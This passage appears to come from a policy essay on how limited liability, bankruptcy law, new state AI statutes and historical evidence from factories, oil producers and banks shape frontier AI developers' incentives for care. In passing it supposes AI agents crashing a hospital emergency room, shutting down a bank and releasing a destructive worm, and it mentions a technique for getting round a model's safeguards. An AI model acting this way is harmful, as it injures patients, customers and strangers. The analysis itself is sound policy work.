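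Victims can sometimes recover money that the company paid out before it failed. A bankruptcy trustee can undo a payment if the company meant to cheat its creditors. The trustee can also undo a payment if the company did not get fair value in return and either was insolvent at the time or had too little capital left. Dividends and share buybacks bring the company nothing it could use to pay creditors, so disputes over them are usually about whether the company was insolvent. The trustee can generally go back two years under federal law and often four under state law.

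This works badly for a rare disaster. Suppose a developer with $250 billion in cash and no debts spends $50 billion buying back shares, knowing it has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. A federal appeals court held in the *Xonics* case (1988) that a possible future debt should be valued at its size multiplied by its probability, which here is $10 billion. The company has $200 billion left, so it is comfortably solvent. If the disaster happens a month later, its former shareholders will probably keep their $50 billion.

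A second obstacle is a rule that protects payments to investors in listed companies. Unless the company intended to cheat creditors, a trustee usually can't undo a payment for shares if the money passed through a bank or broker. After the newspaper group Tribune went bankrupt in 2008, this rule helped former shareholders keep about $8 billion from a buyout the year before. Many AI founders and employees have also made money by selling shares to other investors. That money never belonged to the company, so its creditors have no claim to it.

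Victims can recover more easily from owners who deliberately move assets out of reach. The oil company Kerr-McGee put its valuable oil and gas business into a new company and left the old one, later called Tronox, with decades of pollution claims. Tronox went bankrupt in 2009. A judge found that Kerr-McGee had meant to hinder its creditors, and Anadarko, which had bought the oil business, settled for $5.15 billion. The Sackler family took about $11 billion out of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, in the years before its bankruptcy. They agreed to return part of it if the court stopped victims from suing them. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy court can't give owners that protection without the victims' consent, and the family then agreed to pay more.

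Companies have also used bankruptcy to contain mass claims while keeping their main business out of bankruptcy. Texas law allows a company to divide into two companies and put all its liabilities in one of them. Johnson & Johnson did this in 2021 with claims that its talcum powder caused cancer, and the new company filed for bankruptcy within days. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2023, holding that the new company wasn't in financial distress because Johnson & Johnson had promised to fund it with up to about $61.5 billion. Two further attempts also failed. Georgia-Pacific, a paper and building-products company, had more success using the same method for asbestos claims in 2017. The new company's bankruptcy delayed the lawsuits for years.

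For AI, this device would mainly affect accidents whose damages a rich developer could afford to pay. It could delay payment and push victims to settle for less. If a disaster bankrupted the whole company, there would be no solvent half left to protect. The greater danger to victims is a structure that the owners set up in advance, such as a poorly funded subsidiary that follows all the corporate formalities.

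### What the new AI statutes add

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. All three require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The laws penalize developers that fail to do so, whether or not anyone is hurt.

The maximum penalties are small. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, has the same limits as New York's and also takes effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The table shows how long each company takes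 to earn the amount of these maximum penalties at its latest reported rate of revenue.

| Company | Time to earn $1 million | Time to earn $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | about 80 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Anthropic | 8 minutes | 23 minutes |
| OpenAI | 13 minutes | 40 minutes |
| A developer with revenue of $500 million a year | 18 hours | 53 hours |

Penalties could add up over many violations, but an attorney general would need to prove more than 220, at $3 million each, to take 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. Amendments lowered SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, and New York's final penalties are lower than those the legislature passed in June 2025, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue for developers of general-purpose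 models, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic.

The state laws don't give victims anything directly. In all three states only the attorney general can collect the penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws expressly create no new right for individuals to sue. When Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he warned against letting a few companies "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", according to the Daily Herald. The law makes it harder for those companies to hide a danger, but it doesn't change who pays for a disaster.

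The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, preserves all rights and remedies under other laws. New York's law preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else is responsible, which may matter when a criminal has misused its model.

The statutes may indirectly increase what developers have to pay. A company that publishes a safety framework and then ignores it gives victims useful evidence of carelessness. Illinois will also require an independent audit every year from 2028. A developer that reports a serious incident within the required 72 hours can't easily claim later that it didn't know of the problem. The Illinois bill requires large developers to disclose major owners, including anyone with 5% of a privately held company but only those with 50% of a listed one. Victims can then identify these owners,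 but the disclosure requirement doesn't make the owners liable.

### Bills that would change what developers owe

An Illinois bill would have limited developers' liability for the disasters they are least able to pay for. Under SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, the developer had to publish a safety protocol and a report on the model, and follow the protocol before release. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by a model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

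Under this bill, a developer that was careless but not reckless would have owed more for a smaller disaster. It could have owed $900 million if its model carried out an unsupervised cyberattack that did $900 million of damage, but would have owed nothing if the same attack did $10 billion of damage. Limited liability stops a company's losses from growing once its money has run out, whereas this bill would have cut them to zero while the company still had plenty of money. It would also have weakened the main advantage of a negligence rule, which is that developers gain from being careful and not just from avoiding recklessness. The shield covered whoever trained the model, so victims might still have been able to sue a partner that had approved the release.

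OpenAI supported the bill, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page lists extended committee deadlines but no committee vote, and on 22 May the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee, where it had started. Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act*, took the opposite approach and set out when developers would be liable for defective AI systems. It would also have treated businesses as developers if they substantially changed the systems they used.

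Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill in autumn 2026 that would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Hawley gave the examples of an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room and one that shuts down a bank so that customers can't get their money.

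Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so the bill would add little for the hospital's injured patients if they can already sue under state law. It could help the bank's customers, whose losses are purely financial. The criminal part may matter more, because a prison sentence doesn't depend on how much money anyone has. But at the same hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers instead.

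Other proposals could help or hinder victims seeking compensation. In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported in September that Senate negotiators were discussing a duty for developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks and a government power to block unsafe releases. The same measure would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of those risks. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

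The wording of such provisions matters to victims because almost all the claims described here come from state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a man sued the maker of a heart catheter that had burst during surgery. Federal law barred states from adding their own safety requirements for devices that the government had approved. The Supreme Court held that an injury claim counted as such a requirement, so the man's widow recovered nothing on those claims. If Congress sets up federal approval for AI models and overrides state requirements in similar terms, a developer with $250 billion in the bank could owe its victims nothing, unless the law also includes a sentence preserving injury claims.

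Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

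## What happened in other industries when owners' liability changed?

Several of these bills would change how much a developer owes for a disaster, and Shavell's model predicts that the developer's spending on care would change too. It is too early to test this prediction on AI companies, but economists have tested it on factories, oil producers and banks, mostly when a court or legislature changed how much the owners of some companies could lose but not the owners of others.

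### Factories after *Bestfoods*

The Supreme Court's 1998 *Bestfoods* ruling narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company pays for its subsidiary's pollution. The federal clean-up law applies to the "owners or operators" of a toxic site but doesn't explain when a parent counts as an operator. Before the ruling, appeals courts in some regions held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. Courts elsewhere made a parent pay only if the government could pierce the corporate veil. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests, so parents gained protection for plants in the first group of regions, while little changed for plants elsewhere.

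*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compares the two groups using emissions that plants reported to the Environmental Protection Agency between 1994 and 2003. The data cover 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. The paper looks at toxic waste released into the ground, for example in landfills, because the clean-up law mainly targets that. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased these releases by 5% to 9% relative to the others. The main comparison is between plants with the same parent in different regions, so the result can't simply reflect some corporate groups being dirtier than others.

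The affected plants seem to have polluted more because they took less care, not because they produced more. They became 15% to 17% less likely to report changes to their production process that reduce pollution, such as modified equipment. Their output and number of employees hardly changed. Akey and Appel suggest that output held steady because much of the cost of preventing or cleaning up ground pollution is fixed, so it doesn't affect how much a plant produces.

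A parent's liability matters only if the subsidiary can't pay, and the increase came from subsidiaries with weak credit records. It was about three times as large where the parent was closer to financial distress, and it was concentrated in companies whose executives earned more when the share price was volatile. This fits the account of shares as an option, although Akey and Appel warn that the affected and unaffected plants in these smaller groups differed in other ways. Companies do not always respond to a large potential loss by taking more risk. Akey and Appel list *Growing Out of Trouble* (Gormley and Matsa, 2010), a study of how companies respond to liability risk, among the evidence against risk-shifting.

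The main result has held up to some demanding checks. Plants without a parent company, which had nothing to gain from the ruling, did not increase their emissions. The effect also remains when any one of the eleven court regions is left out, though eleven is a small number to compare. The exact percentage is less certain than the direction, because nearly 85% of the records show no ground pollution and an average percentage change is hard to interpret when most of the starting values are zero. A separate federal law also continued to regulate waste at working plants, so the study measures the effect of weaker liability with regulation still in place. An industry with little regulation might respond more strongly.

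In 2008 a federal court moved liability in the opposite direction when it decided in the *Apex Oil* case that companies could not use bankruptcy to escape certain clean-up duties. This left less for their lenders. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) finds that lenders then charged more to companies that released the relevant chemicals and were close to bankruptcy, and that those companies polluted less. In the earlier example, lenders would have charged more but still allowed the fast release. The *Apex* result suggests that lenders may also push a company to take more care if its victims' claims take enough of what the lenders would otherwise recover.

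### Texas oil producers and their insurers

In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to buy private insurance against damage that they couldn't pay for themselves. Insurers based each premium on the producer's ability to cover environmental costs and its safety record, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research. A small company that had expected bankruptcy to protect it from the cost of a leaking well now had to pay for that risk in advance.

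Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to compare how small and large producers responded. The small producers' environmental outcomes improved substantially, and they produced less. Most of the production they gave up moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production, which may have done more harm than good, stopped.

The activity level therefore changed in Texas, although it had not in the factories. Shavell's model would predict this, since a premium is a cost of staying in business, while the parents in the *Bestfoods* study were mainly deciding whether to pay for equipment. But the Texas rule both made producers bear more of the expected harm and gave insurers a reason to examine them and charge the careless ones more. The results can't show how much each effect contributed. Small and large producers also own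 different kinds of wells, so other changes in the industry may have affected them differently.

The insurance rule did not end the wider problem. The owner of an exhausted well has to seal it, which typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, and the United States has about 2.1 million unsealed abandoned wells, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). At that cost, sealing them all would take between $42 billion and $378 billion, which may be more than the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

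Some of these liabilities pass from richer companies to poorer ones. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, a 2026 study of American oil and gas, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found that wells earning little money change hands often and tend to go to companies with lower revenue. After the sale, the wells produce about as much as similar unsold wells, but their new owners are less likely to seal them. A small company might buy an old well because it can run it more cheaply, or the seller might want to avoid paying to seal it. The lower rate of sealing suggests the second explanation but doesn't prove it, because sellers may choose to sell the wells that were least likely to be sealed anyway.

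### Small companies in dangerous industries

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, had looked for the same behaviour in industries where workers fall ill many years after exposure to a hazard. The delay gives a large company time to stop doing the hazardous work itself and buy the product from a small company, which may have closed by the time anyone sues.

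Ringleb and Wiggins compared the entry of small corporations into risky and less risky parts of the economy after American liability rules changed in the early 1970s. The rate at which small corporations entered risky industries changed substantially along with the rules, and they concluded that companies may well have been splitting off dangerous work on a significant scale.

This evidence is weaker than the factory study because a count of new companies doesn't show why they entered. Higher liability could attract small companies even if every company could pay its damages in full. For example, it might raise existing producers' costs, and prices might then rise enough for new companies to enter.

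Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, found a different pattern when they compared accidental releases of toxic chemicals across American states, which adopted strict liability for pollution at different times. Strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe. Small companies, which were partly sheltered from liability, may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow. The danger may therefore have moved to small companies that already existed.

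This finding also bears on the dispute between Weil and Ramakrishnan, since it suggests that strict liability can reduce accidents in practice. However, the reduction appears only when the analysis accounts for the possibility that states adopted strict liability because of their pollution problems. If badly polluted states adopted it first, a simple comparison would make the law look useless or even harmful. The correction is reasonable, but the finding depends on the correction being done properly.

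### Bankers with more to lose

American banks provide the longest record of owners who could lose more than they had invested. From the early nineteenth century until the 1930s, most bank shareholders had double liability. If a bank failed, the owner of a share with a face value of $100 could lose what they had paid for it and owe the bank's depositors and other creditors up to $100 more. Congress applied the rule to all national banks in the 1860s. Senator Sherman, who helped design the system, wanted the rule to keep shareholders and directors away from "hazardous operations".

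Each state set its own rule for the banks it chartered, and in 1930 state banks in 34 states still had double liability. *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking* (Esty, 1998) used these differences to study a sample of banks between 1900 and 1915, including 84 publicly traded state banks in California, Illinois and Missouri. Banks under stricter liability held a smaller proportion of risky assets, and the value of their assets and shares fluctuated less. They were also less likely to move into riskier assets after losing money, which is when shareholders with limited liability are most tempted to gamble.

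The three states also differed in many other ways, including their local economies and how closely they supervised banks, which weakens the comparison. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) avoids much of this problem by comparing bankers in New England whose liability depended on when they had married. A wife's property had traditionally passed to her husband, so his creditors could take it. New marital property laws protected it, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect.

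Suppose a banker with $10,000 married someone with $30,000. If the bank failed, a couple who married before the law could lose all $40,000, while a couple who married after it could lose only the banker's $10,000. Bankers in the two groups had the same job and often worked in the same town.

Between 1867 and 1880, banks whose managers married after a law protected some of their household's property from creditors borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873. The effects were strongest for the bankers with the most protected property, whose liability had fallen most. Bankers who married later were presumably younger on average, and younger managers may take more risks anyway, but age alone wouldn't explain that pattern.

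This study is especially relevant to companies run by a small group because it varied how much the managers themselves could lose. Most debate about limited liability concerns shareholders, who may have no say in what the company does.

### Did double liability prevent bank failures?

Historians and economists have disagreed about whether banks with double liability failed less often. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) provides the most careful evidence that double liability helped. It studied about 4,200 state banks during the Great Depression, comparing banks of similar size in neighbouring states with different liability rules. Banks with ordinary limited liability were 29% more likely to get into serious trouble, which included closing, selling themselves to another bank or having to raise emergency capital.

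Double liability is useful for studying incentives because shareholders pay the extra money only after a bank has failed. That money can't keep the bank open by absorbing losses, as more capital would, so any reduction in failures has to come from how people behave beforehand. Aldunate and colleagues also checked national banks, which all had double liability, in the same states and did not find that regional differences explained the result.

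How the banks behaved differently is less clear. In 1928 the limited-liability banks had no more debt and no less cash than the double-liability banks. They may have made worse loans, or taken bigger risks after their first losses. Their depositors may also have been quicker to withdraw money because the shareholders owed nothing extra, and such withdrawals could ruin a bank that had taken no unusual risks. Even if the whole difference was due to double liability, it reduced trouble by only about a fifth, so most of the failures would have happened anyway.

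Other studies are less favourable to double liability. *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) found that double liability reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability in a widespread crisis. According to Aldunate and colleagues, that study's state-level figures for 1892 to 1930 show that states with ordinary limited liability had more bank failures than double-liability states in normal times but fewer in crises. Aldunate and colleagues' own figures for individual banks are probably a better guide to the 1930s, because a state's average can hide large differences in the size and location of its banks.

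Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018), in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, found no sign that double liability made banks safer before the Depression. They compared New York, where state banks had double liability, with New Jersey, where they had limited liability, and used national banks in both states to control for local conditions. Between 1925 and mid-1929, the banks with double liability held no more cash or capital relative to their assets. Aldunate and colleagues would reply that a bank can hide its risks in the quality of its loans. Once the Depression began, the banks with limited liability lost an additional 2.75% of their deposits every six months compared with the banks with double liability.

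Anderson and colleagues explain this by noting that double liability protects depositors as well as threatening shareholders. Depositors who expect shareholders to pay have less reason to watch the bank and withdraw their money when it takes risks, so double liability weakens discipline from depositors while strengthening it from shareholders. The Clemson economist Bodenhorn similarly found that banks borrowed more relative to their capital after a rule change increased shareholders' liability.

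This objection is much weaker when the losses fall on strangers. The owner of a machine that the escaped worm destroyed had no money on deposit with the developer and was not watching it, so promising that person more compensation wouldn't remove any discipline. In this respect, the banking studies may understate the effect of greater liability on an AI company, at least for harm to people who never dealt with it.

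Double liability may also work less well in companies with many shareholders. Wilson and Kane (1996), in *The Demise of Double Liability as an Optimal Contract for Large-Bank Stockholders*, argued that it became less effective at large banks as ownership became more dispersed. An investor who owns 0.01% of a bank has very little influence over its loans, however much they stand to lose. During the Depression, many such investors received bills for the failure of banks they had never helped run, when they could least afford to pay. The resulting resentment helped end double liability after 1933, when federal deposit insurance took over protecting depositors.

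### California without limited liability

If limited liability were very valuable to shareholders, share prices should rise when a state introduces it. Economists could test this in California, where companies did not have limited liability until a reform that began in 1929 and took full effect in 1931. Until then, each shareholder was personally liable for the company's debts in proportion to their holding. Hansmann and Kraakman propose much the same rule, but only for torts.

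*Share Price Changes and the Arrival of Limited Liability in California* (Weinstein, 2003) found no evidence that the state's move to limited liability affected share prices. An earlier draft, *Limited Liability in California* (Weinstein, 2000), found at best weak evidence that the reform led people to form more companies. These results count against the view that investors will not buy shares in large companies unless their losses are capped. Californians had traded such shares without a cap for decades before the reform.

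The evidence from 1931 is much less informative about how liability affects the care companies take. Lawsuits large enough to bankrupt a company were almost unheard of then, so nearly all the debts were owed to lenders and suppliers, who could adjust their terms to suit the liability rule. Weinstein accepts that this limits the lessons for today. Investors did react when the possible damages were larger. Akey and Appel find that around the Supreme Court hearing in *Bestfoods*, shares in the parent companies with the most plants in the affected regions rose by about 1% relative to those of other parents. The ruling itself had no further effect on prices.

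### Would a trillion-dollar developer respond in the same way?

The harms in these studies were mostly frequent and moderate. Cleaning up a site on the federal list cost $43 million on average. Anthropic's $250 billion in cash would pay for about 5,800 such cleanups, and Zhipu's $0.56 billion would pay for 13. The evidence therefore applies most directly to small developers and subsidiaries with little money, which resemble the companies that changed their behaviour most. A large developer can pay for accidents of this size, so the limit on its owners' losses gives it little reason to take less care to prevent them.

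In Shavell's model, a company's care depends on the ratio of its assets to the harm it could cause, so for a disaster that costs trillions, even the largest AI developer is in some ways like a financially weak subsidiary. It is reasonable to expect that developers, too, will take less care when their owners can escape more of the loss, but the estimates of how much less don't apply to AI developers. A subsidiary with poor credit may be worth very little to its parent, whereas a disaster could cost Anthropic's shareholders $1.5 trillion, which might make them careful even without further liability. But they might also give too little attention to a danger that has never ruined a company in their industry, whereas factory owners in the 1990s could see what pollution had cost their competitors.

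The studies also measure the wrong outcomes for this purpose. Routine emissions rose by 5% to 9%, but the chance of a catastrophe may respond much more or much less. In an earlier example, saving a little over $100 million on care made a disaster about forty times more likely. A chemical plant that saves on equipment usually pollutes a bit more each year, which economists can measure, but an AI developer that saves on testing may cause no measurable harm for years. Bank failures are more like disasters in this respect. Thousands of banks failed in the Depression, enough to compare one liability rule with another, but there will never be thousands of frontier developers to compare in the same way.

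The Texas result is the hardest to apply to AI. It depended on insurers who had seen many wells leak and could tell careful producers from careless ones. Insurers have no comparable record for AI catastrophes, and Anthropic doubts that they have the capacity to cover one. Requiring frontier developers to buy the same kind of insurance would not by itself produce accurate premiums.

The findings about who bears the loss seem more likely to apply to AI companies. Under double liability, bank managers and directors usually owned large stakes in their banks, so the rule affected the people who approved the loans. The New England bankers and the executives in the *Bestfoods* study also responded to what they personally stood to gain or lose. Anthropic's founders control the company, so a rule that made only outside shareholders liable might change its decisions less than one that covered the founders.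 Large shareholders without votes, such as Amazon and Google, can still pressure a company that needs their money or chips.

AI developers could also try to avoid liability as companies in other industries have, by moving dangers into other companies, which is no harder for rare dangers than for common ones. A developer could license its model to a small company that runs the riskiest applications, or leave a dangerous experiment to a contractor with rented computers and few assets. Training a frontier model costs far too much for most small companies, so training is harder to split off than an old oil well, but using a model costs much less. If a court held only the small company responsible for an accident, the victims would be in the same position as the neighbours of an unsealed well whose last owner has gone out of business.

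## What else pushes developers towards care, and is it enough?

Besides exposing a developer to damages, an accident could destroy a very valuable business, drive away customers and staff, or bring in regulators. A large enough disaster would also harm the people who run the company, along with everyone else. If developers fear these outcomes enough, they may be careful even though their owners' liability is limited.

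### A trillion dollars to lose

Suppose a developer is worth $1,500 billion, about as much as Anthropic, and any of the disasters in the table would make its shares worthless. Its owners would pay up to $15 billion to remove a 1% chance of such a disaster. The last column shows how much removing that chance would reduce the expected harm to everyone else.

| Harm from the disaster | Most the owners would pay | Reduction in expected harm |
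|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $15 billion | $1 billion |
| $1,500 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| $15,000 billion | $15 billion | $150 billion |

If the harm is $100 billion, the owners have fifteen times as much to lose as the victims, which is a good reason to doubt that limited liability makes the largest developers careless about ordinary accidents. The two losses are equal when the harm reaches $1,500 billion. For any larger harm, the owners would still pay only $15 billion.

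The owners may therefore prefer the more harmful of two designs for a model. Suppose the first has a 1.2% chance of causing $1,500 billion of harm, and the second has a 1% chance of causing $15,000 billion. If the owners would lose $1,500 billion in either case, their expected loss is $18 billion from the first design and $15 billion from the second. They therefore prefer the second, which raises the expected harm from $18 billion to $150 billion.

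A high valuation can also push a developer to hurry, because it depends on future profits that a rival might take. If a six-month delay gave a rival a 10% chance of taking a fifth of the developer's value, the delay would cost the owners $30 billion on average, twice as much as a 1% chance of ruin. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's October filing, the company's core plan is to have its models help build better ones, and it expects to lose to rivals if that fails.

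### Customers, staff and regulators

A disaster would destroy a developer's value largely by driving customers away, so the loss of customers isn't an extra restraint on top of the $1,500 billion. But customers, staff and regulators can also react to small accidents and poor practices long before any disaster, and their reactions might make one less likely.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how hiring can encourage responsible practices at other companies. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and he gives no figures for it. It is still plausible, because AI companies compete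 hard for a small number of researchers.

Customers are less dependable, because they mostly notice harm to themselves. A bank that is happy with a model has little reason to drop it because an agent running on it damaged a stranger's computers. A large customer can also punish a developer for being too cautious. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic has challenged the designation in court, with mixed results so far. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or avoid buying its products.

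Regulators can stop a company from selling a model before anyone is hurt, and this threat works even if the company couldn't pay damages. The federal government made Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But according to Fortune (2026), these restrictions came with few rules and little transparency. The Next Web reports that the government said it was concerned about a technique for getting round Fable 5's safeguards, while Anthropic said the technique had exposed only minor weaknesses that were already known. If developers can't tell what would have satisfied the government, they learn little about how much care to take.

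Staff who object to a company's conduct can resign. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with Anthropic, and that a former employee, Jacob Coxon, spoke at a protest outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. Such departures embarrass the company, but they also remove the employees most likely to object.

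### Would executives risk their own lives?

A disaster that killed everyone would kill the developer's executives and investors too, and limited liability wouldn't protect them. That risk gives them a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on courts or share prices.

Sharing the danger gives the people who influence a developer much less reason for care than the full harm would. Suppose there are 10,000 such people, and each values their own life at $1 billion, more than seventy times the figure that American agencies use. A 1 in 10,000 chance of death would cost them $1 billion in total. At the agencies' figure, the same chance would cost the American public about $466 billion. If these people considered only their own safety, they would spend about 0.2% of what the danger justified. Many of them also care about other people's lives, but that restraint comes from conscience rather than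 from the danger they share.

Shared danger does even less to prevent disasters that most people would survive. If a disaster killed a million Americans at random, an executive's chance of being among them would be about 0.3%. A 1% chance of that disaster would add about 1 in 34,000 to the executive's risk of death, roughly a quarter of an average American's risk of dying on the roads in a year. Yet the disaster could do many times more harm than the company is worth. The owners' fear of losing the business and their fear for their own lives are therefore both too weak to ensure enough care when a disaster would do more than $1.5 trillion of harm but not cause human extinction.

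Executives may also expect personal benefits from AI that make a large risk seem worth taking. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who expected to live 30 more years without advanced AI and 60 with it would accept almost a 50% chance of dying if they cared only about their average lifespan. People who expect less from AI would accept much less risk, but an executive's decision exposes them to the larger risk anyway.

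The people who run developers also disagree about the odds. Suppose each of five companies would hold back a model if it thought the chance of a global catastrophe was above 2%. They study the same evidence and estimate the chance at 1%, 3%, 5%, 8% and 13%. The average estimate is 6%, but the first company releases its model. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. The more companies there are, the more likely it is that at least one badly underestimates the danger. People who think the danger is very high are also less likely to be running an AI company.

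Full liability alone would not ensure that developers take care. A company that believes its model is safe doesn't expect to pay damages, however large they could be, so it would be careless under limited or full liability unless someone outside the company set a price for the risk.

### Boards with a mission

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given some power to people who are supposed to put a public mission ahead of profit. Their status as public benefit corporations is the weakest part of this arrangement, because it doesn't tell directors how much weight to give to interests other than profit. Before Anthropic's listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status might lead some investors to value the shares less. Anthropic sold them above its planned price range, so either investors didn't mind the status or they didn't expect it to cost them much.

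The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power. Anthropic describes its trustees as financially disinterested experts in fields such as AI safety and national security, so unlike shareholders, they would not profit from a risky release. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees cannot order the company to delay a model, but they can choose directors who would delay it or who would replace the chief executive.

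The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. If he is right, the trust could check an individual executive, or later managers who cared less about safety, but it couldn't force caution on the founders and staff if they were united against the trust.

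OpenAI's foundation has stronger formal powers. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, it has been able to appoint and remove every director of the operating company. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model, and OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that directors would consider only the mission when making decisions about safety and security. But when the reorganisation took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The foundation also owns a stake in the company worth $167 billion, so if caution lowered OpenAI's value by 10%, the foundation would have around $17 billion less for its charitable work.

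OpenAI's earlier nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 staff threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Many of them held shares they expected to sell soon. The directors accused Altman of not being consistently candid and did not point to a particular danger, so the episode was not a clear test of whether a board can enforce safety. It does suggest that a board's legal power to dismiss an executive is of little use if the staff can leave with the executive.

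Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no comparable bodies, so even a very good mission board would restrain only some of the leading developers.

### Benefits that developers don't keep

Full liability could also discourage useful releases, as Ramakrishnan fears, because innovators usually keep only a small part of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the American economy kept about 2.2% of this value between 1948 and 2001. That is an average across many industries, and AI developers might keep much more, or even less if rivals copy their models quickly.

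Suppose a model brings $500 billion in benefits but also helps criminals commit many small frauds, which cost their victims $20 billion. At Nordhaus's rate, the developer keeps $11 billion of the benefits. If it had to pay for all the fraud, it would lose $9 billion, so it wouldn't release a model that would make society $480 billion better off.

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability for misuse would produce results that virtually all courts would reject. One of his examples is a model that teaches coding so well that a beginner learns enough to hack into a crypto wallet. It seems wrong to make the developer pay for the theft just because its model taught coding well. He prefers negligence partly because it is more sensitive to the benefits an activity brings to other people.

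This is a strong argument against making developers pay for every harm, but a poor defence of limited liability. Suppose a second model brings the same $500 billion in benefits and causes no fraud, but has a 0.1% chance of causing $20,000 billion of harm. The expected harm is again $20 billion. But if the developer is worth $1,500 billion, its owners can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is only $1.5 billion and they release the model. Under strict liability with a cap on losses, the developer would withhold the model that helps petty criminals and release the one that could cause a catastrophe, although both do the same harm on average.

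Benefits that developers don't capture are also a reason to avoid needless delay. If a model would bring the public $500 billion a year, a six-week delay costs about $58 billion. Society should accept that cost only if the extra testing lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by at least 0.6 percentage points. A developer that considers only its own profit ignores the public's lost benefits and most of the harm that testing would prevent.

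### Do developers spend too little on safety?

Developers' disclosures about their safety work mostly cover staff and computing power. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Nolan reports that by November it had also moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to work indefinitely on safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. If a hundred such people cost $1 million a year each, the total is about 0.15% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its latest rate. But the models they would otherwise have built may be worth far more than their pay.

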